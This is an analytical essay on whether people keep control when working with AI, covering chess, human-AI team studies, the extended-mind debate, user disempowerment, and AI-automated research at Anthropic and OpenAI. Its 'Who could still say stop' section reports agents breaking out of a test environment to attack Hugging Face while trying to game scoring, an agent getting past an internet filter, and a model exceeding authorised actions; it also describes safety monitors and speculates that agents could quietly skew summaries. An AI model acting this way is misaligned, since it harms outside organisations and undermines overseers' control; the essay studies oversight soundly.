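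A larger comparison, *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, covers all eight tournaments, held from 2005 to 2008. It uses a later program, Stockfish 4, to judge 850 freestyle performances against 849 by computers playing alone in the same years. Freestyle teams took 85 of the top 100 places for choosing the move that Stockfish rated best. They took slightly fewer than half of the top 100 places on two other measures, which estimate how much a player's moves worsened the position. The first result may overstate the human contribution, because a team that consults several programs and plays the move most of them recommend will tend to agree with another program even if the person adds nothing.

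The comparison covers chess programs only up to 2013. Programs have since become so strong that a person who overrules one during a game is usually making a mistake. In top correspondence chess, where players have days to think and may use computers, nearly every game now ends in a draw, so a person can add little.

A player today who copies every move from a program wants to win, just as the amateurs of 2005 did. The human share of the thinking has fallen almost to nothing, but the moves still serve the player's goal. This is easy in chess because the rules fix the goal, whereas in most other work someone has to keep deciding what counts as a good result.

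### What AI adds to a person's work

Outside chess, too, people add less when the AI is better than they are. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the human alone, the AI alone and the two together. The paper gives differences as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores, with a small correction for small samples. If scores typically spread by 10 points, a *g* of 0.5 is a gap of 5 points.

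Human-AI combinations did better than humans alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two working alone (*g* = −0.23). When the human was the stronger one, the combination did better than either alone (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was stronger, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54).

In one of the experiments, people got the same kind of help on different tasks from AI systems that were right 73% of the time. Working alone, people were right 55% of the time when spotting fake hotel reviews and 81% of the time when classifying birds. With the AI, they reached 69% on the reviews, below the AI alone, and 90% on the birds, above both the AI alone and people alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI.

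A rough calculation shows that a partnership gains or loses mainly in how it settles disagreements. The calculation assumes that the human and the AI make mistakes independently, although real mistakes are not independent because some cases are hard for everyone. On the hotel reviews, both would be right in 40% of cases and exactly one of them in 48%. To score 69% overall, people must have sided with the right one in about 60% of those disagreements, and they would have had to do so in 69% of them to equal the AI. On the birds, the same calculation implies that people sided with the right one in about 86% of disagreements.

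The kind of task also mattered. Combinations showed losses when people chose between fixed options (*g* = −0.27) and seemed to show gains when they created something, such as a text or an image (*g* = 0.19). The gain is based on only 34 results and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task probably isn't. In over 95% of the systems, the human made the final decision after seeing the AI's suggestion. Only three experiments assigned parts of the task to the human and the AI in advance.

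Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published an update to their analysis in *AutoAnalysis*, limited to generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. They pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers and found nearly the same pattern. Combinations again beat humans alone (*g* = 0.53), which puts the average person with AI ahead of about 70% of people without it, if scores follow a bell curve. Combinations again did worse than the better of the human or the AI alone (*g* = −0.35). This second figure rests on much less evidence, because only 54 of the 451 experiments tested the AI by itself, and it shrinks to −0.20 without the outliers.

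Human-AI combinations did better in the update when the human and the AI divided the work. This fits what the earlier review suggested. However, the researchers ran many such comparisons without correcting for their number, and they call the results exploratory. The update includes only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear, so its evidence must lag behind the strongest models.

The update was itself produced by people working with AI. The researchers set the question and the rules for including papers in advance, and AI agents then screened over 15,000 records, read the papers and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each step. A second agent, built on another company's model, agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions on full papers. The researchers did a tiny fraction of the reading, but the review would have been different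 if they had asked another question.

### A day of product development at Procter & Gamble

Laboratory tasks rarely let people choose what to aim for. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2026) describes a field experiment at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble that came closer to ordinary work. Between May and July 2024, employees spent a day developing new products for their own business units. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, with or without an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4. Each pair combined someone from research and development with someone from the commercial side. The published analysis covers 791 people, while the 2025 working paper of the same title gives the number as 776.

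Expert judges rated the quality of the proposals without knowing which ones had involved AI. The gains below are in standard deviations, relative to one person working without AI.

| Who did the work | Gain in quality | Extra chance of a top-10% proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Pair without AI | 0.24 | 3.7 points (not significant) |
| One person with AI | 0.37 | 1.9 points (not significant) |
| Pair with AI | 0.39 | 9.2 points |

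One person with AI did about as well as a pair without it. Among people working alone without AI, researchers tended to propose technical ideas, while commercial staff tended to propose commercial ones. This difference disappeared with AI.

The experiment had no condition in which the AI worked alone, so it cannot show how much the people added. Other results suggest that many of them left much of the work to the AI. A substantial share of those with AI kept more than three-quarters of its sentences in their final proposals, although others kept none and seem to have used it only to try out ideas. Everyone first listed five ideas and chose one to develop. Pairs without AI picked the best of their five about half the time, compared with 37% for those with AI and 20% expected by chance. Dell'Acqua and colleagues suspect that the AI's approving tone weakened people's judgement, or that people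 had a poorer grasp of ideas they had not worked out themselves. Those with AI still chose better ideas on average, because all five of their ideas were better to begin with.

The AI improved the options, but people got slightly worse at choosing among them. This is a clear gain for a company that wants good proposals, but it is less reassuring about who is steering, because choosing is the step where a person's own aims can most influence the outcome.

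### Whether an AI can be part of a mind

Some philosophers would say that a person with the right kind of tool has a larger mind, and that it is a mistake to ask separately what the person does and what the tool does. Andy Clark and David Chalmers made the classic case for this in *The Extended Mind* (1998). In their example, Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he needs to know in a notebook he carries. He looks up the address in the notebook and goes too.

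Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed this before he looked it up, because the entry in his notebook explains his trip in the same way that Inga's memory explains hers. Their general principle is that if a process outside the head would count as thinking had it happened inside, it is thinking.

They did not want to count every book in reach as part of someone's mind, so they named four features of Otto's case:

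- he has the notebook with him constantly and rarely acts without consulting it;
- he can get at the information easily;
- he accepts what he finds there automatically;
- he consciously accepted the information at some time in the past, and it is in the notebook because he did.

They were unsure about the fourth, since people can pick up beliefs without ever consciously accepting them.

The best-known objection comes from Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa, who accuse Clark and Chalmers of confusing what a mind is connected to with what it is made of. A mathematician may need a pencil to work out a sum, but the pencil doesn't think. They add that marks on paper have meaning only because people give it to them, whereas a thought has meaning of its own. Clark replies that nobody claims the pencil thinks, and that a single neuron doesn't think either but is still part of something that does.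 He also denies that every part of a thinking process must carry meaning of its own. This answers the objection about the pencil, but it leaves the four features as the only way to tell a part of the mind from a handy object.

A chatbot on a phone easily has the first two features. It lacks the fourth because it composes new answers, which its user cannot have already accepted. If we drop the fourth, as Clark and Chalmers were partly inclined to do, the case depends mostly on the third, automatic acceptance. This is awkward because a user who accepts every answer without thought then has a better claim to an extended mind than one who checks, but less control over what he believes. Otto can reasonably trust his notebook because he wrote it, whereas a chatbot's answers depend on choices that a company made in training it.

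In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), Clark argues that people have always built thinking systems out of brains and tools. He traces the fear that new tools will diminish our minds back at least to Plato's worry that writing would weaken memory, and points out that human players of the board game Go became more inventive after programs surpassed them. But he thinks people will need to get much better at judging what to trust and when. That seems right, and it departs somewhat from the case of Otto, whose notebook counted as part of his mind partly because he never questioned it.

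Even if Clark and Chalmers are right that Otto's notebook is part of his mind, he only gets the museum's address from it and must decide for himself whether he wants to see the exhibition. An AI can also take part in that decision.

### When people hand over their judgements

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, tried to measure how often this goes wrong. Most of the evidence comes from 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with Anthropic's assistant Claude in one week of December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, and another, Raymond Douglas, co-wrote *The Choice Transition*.

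They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgments are not authentically her own, or her actions do not fit her values. In their example, someone has to decide whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI could lead her to believe that the forest is worthless scrub. It could pressure her into ranking jobs above nature when that isn't her real view. Or she could ask it to write her public comment, then send what it wrote even though it misstates her position. Losing a skill does not count by itself, because someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS still gets where she wants to go.

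A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. Claude models sorted the conversations by severity. In a mild case involving actions, someone asks whether to send a message now but still makes the decision. In a severe case, someone hands the AI many decisions in different parts of life. Severe potential was most common for false beliefs, at 0.076% of conversations. The rates for value judgements and actions were lower, but each was above 0.01%.

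Around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those about software, which made up about 40% of all use. In a typical severe case, people asked what to say to a romantic partner, sent the AI's wording unchanged, and came back to ask what to say next.

In some conversations, the harm seemed to have already happened. The researchers found signs that people had adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations (about 720 in the sample) and had acted against their own values in 0.018% (about 270). Some people who had sent messages the AI drafted regretted it immediately and felt the words weren't really theirs. Most of those who had adopted false beliefs, such as belief in an elaborate conspiracy, continued to hold them.

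These counts are probably too low, as Sharma and colleagues acknowledge. They looked at each conversation separately, and someone who regrets a message may never return to tell the chatbot. A person whose values have slowly shifted would have nothing to regret, and although the researchers found no such case, their method could hardly have detected one. The classifiers also err in both directions, and rates may differ for other companies' assistants. The study is therefore better evidence of where the problem is concentrated than of how common it is.

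In a second set of over 500,000 conversations, which users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025, moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common over the year, particularly from about June 2025. The data don't show whether the models changed, the users changed, or different users began to leave ratings. Users gave conversations with this potential a thumbs-up more often than average, but less often than average when they had visibly acted or judged against their own values. A company that trained its models on such ratings alone would be rewarding disempowering answers. In a test, one of Anthropic's preference models, which score answers during training, neither strongly encouraged nor strongly discouraged such answers.

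One person's love life has little effect on the future, but Sharma and colleagues worry that human-AI teams could have a larger one. They expect people to compete with these teams before competing with AI agents alone. If the teams win because they are faster, and their work drifts away from what their human members value, important work could come to serve nobody's values very well, even with a person in every team. The study has no evidence that this is happening in workplaces.

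### When the AI does exactly what someone wants

Most of these cases involve an AI that flatters or misleads, but Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, argue that a truthful AI that does what its user intends could still leave that user with less control. Safety researchers often treat a person's intentions as a fixed target for an AI. Mitelut and colleagues argue that intentions come from biology, upbringing and surroundings, and that a helpful AI becomes part of those surroundings. A system that only maximises a user's satisfaction, and can change her wishes as well as meet them, will eventually make them easier to meet. The recommender systems that Kenton and colleagues describe raise the same problem.

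This narrowing can happen even when the AI has no stake in it. Mitelut and colleagues ran simulations in which an honest adviser learned from experience what to recommend, and early chance differences grew into lasting ones. Suppose a woman asks an AI to choose among four restaurants that she would, over many visits, enjoy equally, at 6 out of 10. The AI starts with an estimate of 5 for each and moves it halfway towards her rating after every visit. Her first evening at restaurant A goes well and she gives it 8, so its estimate rises to 6.5. Her first visit to restaurant B goes badly and she gives it 4, so its estimate falls to 4.5. The AI now recommends A, and ordinary visits keep A's estimate near 6, so it never sends her back to B or tries the other two. Every recommendation is honest, and she enjoys most of the meals. After a year, she may well say that A is the kind of place she likes,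 although she would have enjoyed the other three just as much.

An adviser that sometimes tried something new would avoid this trap, so the narrowing is not inevitable, at least in a case this simple. Mitelut and colleagues go further. They think that AI built to fulfil intentions will converge on reducing people's control, so designers must make preserving that control a separate goal. They anticipate the objection that anyone who asks for help already intends to keep control, and reply that almost no one builds systems that account for this intention. But their argument for convergence depends on the AI being able to gain by changing what people want, and an assistant that answers one question and stops has little opportunity to do so.

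They also suggest that an AI able to predict someone's choices well enough (for example, with over 30% accuracy) could be said to pre-empt that person's agency. This seems wrong, because a waiter who knows what a regular customer will order has not taken the decision away from her. Her control is at risk when the prediction starts to affect which options she is offered.

More usefully, the paper points out that a person's feeling of being in control can be wrong. Psychologists have found that people can feel they caused something when they did not, and can cause something without feeling that they did. Asking someone whether she still felt in charge would therefore not reveal whether an AI had shaped her choices.

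### A chatbot whose wishes people carried out

In all these cases the goals start with a person, but in the rare case of Truth Terminal, they seemed to come from the machine. Andy Ayrey, an artist and independent AI researcher in New Zealand, had let two copies of Claude talk to each other at length, which produced a mock religion based on an old, obscene internet joke. He then trained a version of Meta's Llama model on conversation logs, including many of his own with Claude, and in mid-2024 gave it an account on X under the name Truth Terminal. Its posts included jokes, prophecies, and wishes for money, better hardware and its own freedom.

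In July 2024, after an exchange with Truth Terminal's account, the investor Marc Andreessen sent it an unconditional grant of $50,000 in bitcoin. That October, someone created a cryptocurrency called Goatseus Maximus, or GOAT, based on the same joke. The account endorsed it, and within weeks the coins in circulation were worth more than $1 billion on paper. People also sent coins to a wallet associated with the bot, and the wallet's holdings were soon worth more than $1 million on paper. GOAT later lost most of its value.

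Andreessen confirmed the grant, and the coin's history is on a public ledger. The bot did not create the coin or control its money, although in the popular version of the story an AI invented a cryptocurrency, made itself rich and set about pursuing its own plans. Ayrey controlled the money, and he says he also screened what the bot posted. Outsiders cannot tell how different the account would have looked without him.

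Of the four parts of agency, the posts supplied something like goals, and people supplied nearly all of the planning and implementation. But most of those people had their own goals. The traders who bought GOAT mostly wanted to sell it at a profit, and few cared whether a chatbot got better hardware. The model's words clearly affected what happened, since the traders might have bought a different coin if it had taken up a different joke. There is much less reason to think that the results followed what the bot wanted, or that it wanted anything. Like the ideology on Cotton-Barratt and Douglas's list of possible steerers, Truth Terminal depended on its followers to act. It also shows that a good joke can be enough to get people to carry out a machine's stated wishes for fun or profit.

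### When "augmented human" is the right description

The amount of work an AI does is a poor guide to whether its user is an augmented human. In *AutoAnalysis*, the researchers read almost none of the papers but still decided what the review was about. Someone who writes every message to his girlfriend himself but asks a chatbot whether he loves her has handed over less work, but a more important judgment.

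The description fits when the results follow the person's aims. The substitution test checks for this, and at this scale researchers could run it. They could recruit people who want opposite things, such as supporters and opponents of the forest project, and have them write public comments with and without the same AI. If the two groups' comments are as far apart with the AI as without it, the AI is adding ability. If the comments move closer together and the writers don't notice, it is adding aims as well. At Procter & Gamble, the proposals of researchers and commercial staff moved closer together. That was probably a benefit, since both groups wanted a good product and each lacked the other's knowledge, but an average of opposing political aims would look much the same in the data.

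This experiment would miss the slower change that Mitelut and colleagues describe, in which a person's aims shift. That change could be looked for when AI companies replace their models, which they do every few months, often for millions of users at once. If users' stated goals then shifted toward the new model's habits, some of those goals must have been coming from the model. Good advice changes people's minds too, so a shift alone proves little. The case for calling these users augmented humans would be weaker if they rejected the new goals after some time away from the AI, or if the only reason they could give for them was that the AI had suggested them.

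Bad results that keep getting past the person would also rule out the description, even if his aims never changed. The shoppers tested Claudius this way with their onion contract, and one could test a human supervisor similarly by slipping in a proposal that he would certainly reject if he understood it. A person who approves it has stopped supplying judgement, whatever his job title. The risk grows with the volume of work, because people can't catch bad proposals they have no time to read.

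## An AI company that hands research to its own models

People in a company that runs thousands of AI agents at once can read only a small part of what the agents produce, whereas a person who works with one AI can, given time, read everything it drafts. Anthropic and OpenAI are the clearest examples of such companies, because both use their own models for much of the work of building the next ones. They are also the closest so far to the corporation that Cotton-Barratt and Douglas imagined, which plans with AI and keeps some human judgement.

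Nearly all the figures on how far this has gone come from the two companies, which sell the models whose usefulness they are measuring. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the evidence as "almost fully dependent on patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". The main exception is METR, whose staff spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic between August and October 2026 but could publish only part of what they saw.

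### What it means for Claude to "lead" research

In September 2026, Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which introduced a prototype called the R&D Automation Index. By this index, Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development as of August. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* puts the figure at less than 1% in February, and The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* puts it at 1% in March. Nearly all of the rise therefore came within six months.

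The scale behind the index comes from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). O\*NET is a US database that breaks about 1,000 jobs down into tasks, and Epoch AI wanted a more detailed list for AI research. It divided the work into six categories: deciding what to work on, designing experiments, building code and datasets, running things, analysing results, and communicating. These contain over sixty tasks, each rated from 0 to 5.

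| Level | What the AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing useful | Everything |
| 1 | Occasional look-ups, brainstorming or polishing | The work, much as before |
| 2 (assists) | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Mostly drive, and review everything |
| 3 (collaborates) | Large chunks, under close direction | Make the decisions and join the pieces |
| 4 (leads) | Most of the task, from a high-level request | Supervise, correct and approve |
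| 5 (autonomous) | The whole task | Little or nothing |

Suppose a researcher wonders whether filtering some of the training data would improve a model. At level 3, she asks an agent to write the filter, checks it, asks for a test, and decides what to compare. At level 4, she asks the agent to find out whether the filter helps, corrects it if it makes a bad comparison, and approves the result. At level 5, the agent would notice the problem with the data, build the filter, test it, and start using it without anyone asking. Anthropic places more than 90% of its research at level 3 or above, but none of the work it measured reached level 5.

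The word "leads" therefore somewhat overstates Claude's role. Someone who leads a project normally has a say in its purpose, but at level 4 a person still supplies the purpose and can reject the outcome. This is closer to the relationship between the employer and the web designer in *Decomposing Agency*. A researcher could also hand over every task on the list at level 4 and still choose all of the projects, so the 26% does not mean that Claude makes a quarter of the company's decisions.

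The ratings also deserve some caution. Anthropic used its own models to make them, so Claude was in effect rating how much Claude had done. The models worked from internal records such as Slack messages and documents, which may miss much of the work that people settle in conversation, whereas agents write down nearly everything. Epoch AI calls its ratings "quite subjective" and warns that its list, which came from reading and brainstorming, may miss tasks, especially new ones.

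A lenient judge would have inflated the February figure too, so leniency alone can't easily explain the rise. But a figure that counts only tasks past a threshold can jump after a modest change. Suppose people do 55% of the supervising they used to do on each of 100 tasks, and the judge awards level 4 once this falls below half. If a slightly better model lowers it to 45%, the share of tasks that the AI leads goes from none to all. Real tasks surely vary more than this, but the same effect could account for part of the increase.

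### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI had announced a similar milestone eleven days earlier. In *Research acceleration* (2026), it claimed to have reached its goal of an "automated research intern" by September. It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI set this goal, chose the measurements and judged that it had succeeded.

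By mid-August, the median OpenAI researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices the company charges customers, and the heaviest-using tenth were each using more than $7,000. Until June, the agents ran for fewer total hours than the human staff worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 working days for every day of human labour. A researcher who spent all day checking this work would have about two and a half hours to review each eight hours of it.

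The agents still needed help with longer tasks. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. OpenAI used an AI classifier to identify which tasks were successful. The figure doesn't distinguish between kinds of intervention, so restarting a crashed program and telling the agent that it is answering the wrong question would both count, although only the second supplies judgement.

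OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by Epoch AI's categories. Every kind of work grew between January and August, with large increases in technical help and experiment monitoring. High-level planning remained a very small fraction of what the agents wrote. This is some evidence that people still do the planning, but the amount of text is a poor measure of planning. An agent's one-line recommendation to drop a plan could matter more than 10,000 lines of code it writes to carry one out.

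### How much faster the companies are moving

Anthropic's staff think its models make them much faster. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's strongest model, let them produce about four times as much. This result comes from gentic.news's automated summary of Anthropic's June report, *When AI builds itself*. By October, some answers in informal Slack polls had reached 12 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR treated the Slack answers as very weak evidence because staff gave them with little thought and because one person's gain in output is not the same as the company's.

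Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gave a low-confidence outside guess in April that the models sped up the staff's labour by about 1.55 times. That figure doesn't measure how fast the models improve, which also depends on computing power and on the steps that nobody has sped up.

The index shows why the gap can be so large. Suppose that the 26% of work Claude leads is measured by working time and now takes no time, and that each step has to wait for the one before. If everything else took as long as before, the company would finish in 74% of the original time, or about 1.35 times as fast. To double its pace, it would also have to do the remaining work about 1.5 times as fast.

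Whether Anthropic has doubled its pace of research is in dispute. Its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the technical document published with the model in September 2026, reported no sustained doubling due to AI. The commentator thezvi recalls in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the card estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. The card for a later model, Haiku 5.5, put the speed-up at 1.7 times.

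METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives a higher estimate, partly because it included models Anthropic had not yet released. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power and headcount. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

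The estimate relies on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 that score had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways to analyse the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the figure to 1.4. METR suggests that this difference may arise because Anthropic's older models were better than their scores suggested, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. The first explanation would mean that some of the measured acceleration isn't real. METR also notes that benchmarks cover work that is easy to check, which could exaggerate the real improvement.

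METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it. If the pace doubled from 1 to 2 and AI supplied 80% of the increase, AI alone raised it to 1.8. METR's central estimate is therefore compatible with the statement in the Opus 5.5 card, which concerned a doubling due to AI. The same calculation gives 2.6 at the top of METR's range, which would not be compatible.

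The difference matters because Anthropic has committed to thresholds for automated research and itself decides whether it has crossed them. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. According to thezvi, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further and wrote that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" seemed to have been crossed.

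Outsiders can't settle this from the published data, because Anthropic had the right to redact METR's assessment and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details would show other developers how to speed up. That is a reasonable worry, but the redactions also keep most outsiders from seeing the best evidence on what AI contributes to Anthropic.

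### One experiment, from proposal to result

People could still make all of the important choices at a faster company. We can check whether they do by following one experiment, such as the researcher's test of filtered training data, from the idea to the decision about what to do next.

OpenAI says that people set its research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. But models are getting better at proposing what to do next. According to gentic.news, Anthropic compared the next step its researchers took with the step its best model would have taken. The model's choice was better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. If these figures are right, a researcher who wants good results has a growing reason to follow the model's suggestions. However, the figures cover only the next step in a project that a person has started, and don't measure how well a model would choose the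 project's purpose.

The agents then write the code, start the experiment and watch it run. People have handed over this stage more fully than any other. In August, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time on its main internal platform. At OpenAI, fewer researchers came to the office hours that teams held to help with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them.

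Interpreting results is harder to hand over to models. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two then-unpublished papers. The agents did all of the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar outcome. Two papers are a very small sample, and the original authors may be hard to please on questions they have already answered themselves. Still, this is one of the few tests that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI ran, and the agents failed at judging whether an answer is any good. McCandlish similarly interprets METR's findings as showing that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training a model by itself.

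People therefore still need to check what the agents produce, and there is much more to check. He et al. (July 2026) studied 802 developers at a firm whose code output doubled. If reviewers there get no extra hours, they must either spend half as long on each change or let half of the changes wait. Anthropic has the same problem on a larger scale. Claude writes more than 80% of the code the company adopts, and human review has become the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. This makes it tempting to let another model review the code, which would remove the delay but also the human check.

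The agents also have influence because they select what the researcher sees, even if she reads all of it. Suppose agents run 200 variations of the data filter and summarise the ten that look most promising, and the researcher picks two to develop. The agents have already ruled out 190 options that she will never see. If she wanted something different, she would still be choosing from the same ten unless she told the agents to search differently. The employees at Procter & Gamble who chose among AI-assisted ideas were in a similar position.

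Finally, someone must decide whether the idea deserves a place in a large training run, which uses computing power that other teams also want. OpenAI says people make these decisions, and nothing published about Anthropic suggests otherwise. Anthropic has disclosed how it divided its research computing power during one week in July. About 6% of the total went to safety work, compared with 12% of the portion used for research done by AI. People may have assigned Claude more safety projects, so the higher share doesn't show that Claude cares more about safety than its colleagues do. Anthropic counted work as capability work if it served safety and capability equally, so both figures are conservative.

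### Who could still say stop

Events in the summer of 2026 tested whether people could overrule all this activity. Between 11 and 13 July, a large group of OpenAI's agents taking a test of hacking skill broke out of their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR found in a separate investigation that the agents mainly seemed to be trying to learn how the test would be scored, which nobody at OpenAI had asked them to do.

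According to OpenAI's incident report, Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. That day it shut down the service its training depended on, then brought it back with heavy restrictions. For two weeks it also stopped reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release, and it kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Some of Anthropic's models had broken into outside organisations during tests, and on 31 August Anthropic announced that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

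A second round followed in September. On the 20th, an agent in training at OpenAI got past a filter on its internet access and asked an outside chatbot questions. OpenAI stopped that run and then, the Press Trust of India reported, paused other training and testing of its most capable models and any use of them with tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. A few days later, Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

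The pauses are good evidence that people held the final say. They were expensive and affected the companies' most valuable models, and there is no sign that any agent took part in the decisions or managed to resist them.

But the people in charge could only overrule what they knew about. OpenAI apparently did not realise that it had anything to stop until nine days after the attack on Hugging Face began, and Hugging Face noticed first. As far as anyone knows, the agents weren't trying to avoid a pause, but agents that were trying would have had those nine days to prepare for one.

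The pauses also redirected the work more than they reduced it. On 7 August, OpenAI confined its Astra model to more secure environments after early signs that it might be dangerously good at hacking. In the following week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%, while the amount used for other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the fall. These numbers imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the total, and that the total fell by only about 2%. OpenAI's managers could restrict work on one model, but the organisation shifted most of the freed computing power to others. OpenAI concludes that computing power restricted by new controls will be put to other uses.

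Smaller interventions are mostly automatic. At Anthropic, a monitor checks every agent action before it happens. In August, it analysed more than a billion decisions and blocked one in 47,000, or at least 21,000. A second system looks for problems afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach a person. People now do little of the checking, though they designed both systems and can change them.

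### Whether the aims have changed or only the speed

By the four parts of agency, the two companies look like this:

| Part | People | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | Set the company's aims and research priorities | Choose sub-goals within tasks, and sometimes pursue aims nobody set |
| Situational awareness | Read summaries and a small sample of the work | Monitor experiments and each other, and summarise the results |
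| Planning | Choose projects and allocate computing power | Suggest next steps and plan the work within a task |
| Implementation | Approve outputs and run the largest decisions | Write most of the code (at Anthropic) and run experiments |

AI has taken over much of the implementation and a good deal of the awareness, and it does a growing share of the small-scale planning. People contribute most in the first row of the table, and the substitution test suggests that this row still has the most influence on what the company does. If the leaders of OpenAI decided tomorrow to build only tools for medicine, they could rewrite the agents' instructions, and most of the agents would presumably comply. If the agents came to prefer medicine while the leaders did not, people would notice the wrong experiments running and stop them.

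The result is less clear for an aim that would be hard to notice. If the agents slightly preferred methods that made the next model more like themselves, they could leave a few promising alternatives out of each summary, and every item the researchers read would still look sensible. No one has shown that this is happening. But counts of tasks led, code written and money spent on agents would not reveal it, because they all measure how much work the AI does. A company could try to detect it by adapting the experiment with opposing public comments, giving two research teams the same agents but opposite priorities.

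On present evidence, the companies' speed has changed but their aims have not. Both were trying to build more capable AI before their agents could do much research, and both still are. In the autumn of 2025, OpenAI's leaders announced the goal of building an automated research intern, a year before they claimed to have one. Each company is therefore more accurately described as an augmented group of humans than as a new entity, leaving aside whether any company is an agent in its own right.

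Anthropic and OpenAI are already speeding up, although their leaders say they want a slowdown. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down so that safety work could catch up. METR was at Anthropic at the time, gathering the data that would show the company speeding up. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily, in a post that appeared alongside the company's account of its own acceleration.

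A cynic would conclude that they don't mean it. Anthropic says that if one company stopped alone, another would take the lead, and it has asked for a system in which many companies could slow down together and check on one another. Both explanations may be partly true. If Anthropic's is right, the pace depends less on what anyone there wants than on competition, which Cotton-Barratt and Douglas would call a blind force. Of the three conditions they set out, these companies have unusual foresight about AI and at least profess concern for the long term, but they lack the ability to coordinate. So far, their agents have sped up the research but haven't made it easier for the companies to agree on a pace.

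The division of labour may not last. METR saw no major obstacle to further acceleration over the next twelve months, although it has little confidence in that conclusion. Its interviews also suggested that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger part. OpenAI wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which it says would work under human supervision. But an agent at level 5 on Epoch AI's scale also finds the problem it solves. A company whose agents did that routinely would have let them decide some of what its research should aim for.

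## Two governments that give AI a part in governing

Governments affect more people than AI companies do, and someone who needs a work permit can't get one anywhere else. Two governments have announced that AI will help them govern. In September 2025, Albania gave an AI system called Diella the title of minister, but Diella still has almost no part in the work it was appointed to do. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) plans to move half of its federal government's work to AI agents by about April 2028. The UAE has announced much more than it is known to be running, but its plan would give AI far more influence than Diella's title does.

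### Albania's virtual minister

Diella began in 2025 as an assistant on e-Albania, a website where people and businesses apply for official documents. According to the Greek news site Reporter, Prime Minister Edi Rama announced that September, shortly before starting his fourth term, that Diella would manage and award all public tenders, in which companies compete for government contracts. He promised that the tenders would then be 100% free of corruption. Corruption is one of the main obstacles to Albania's joining the European Union, which Rama wants to achieve by 2030.

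The presidential decree on the new government gave Diella much less than that. It made Prime Minister Rama responsible for creating the virtual minister and for how it works, so he legally kept the power and remained accountable for its use.

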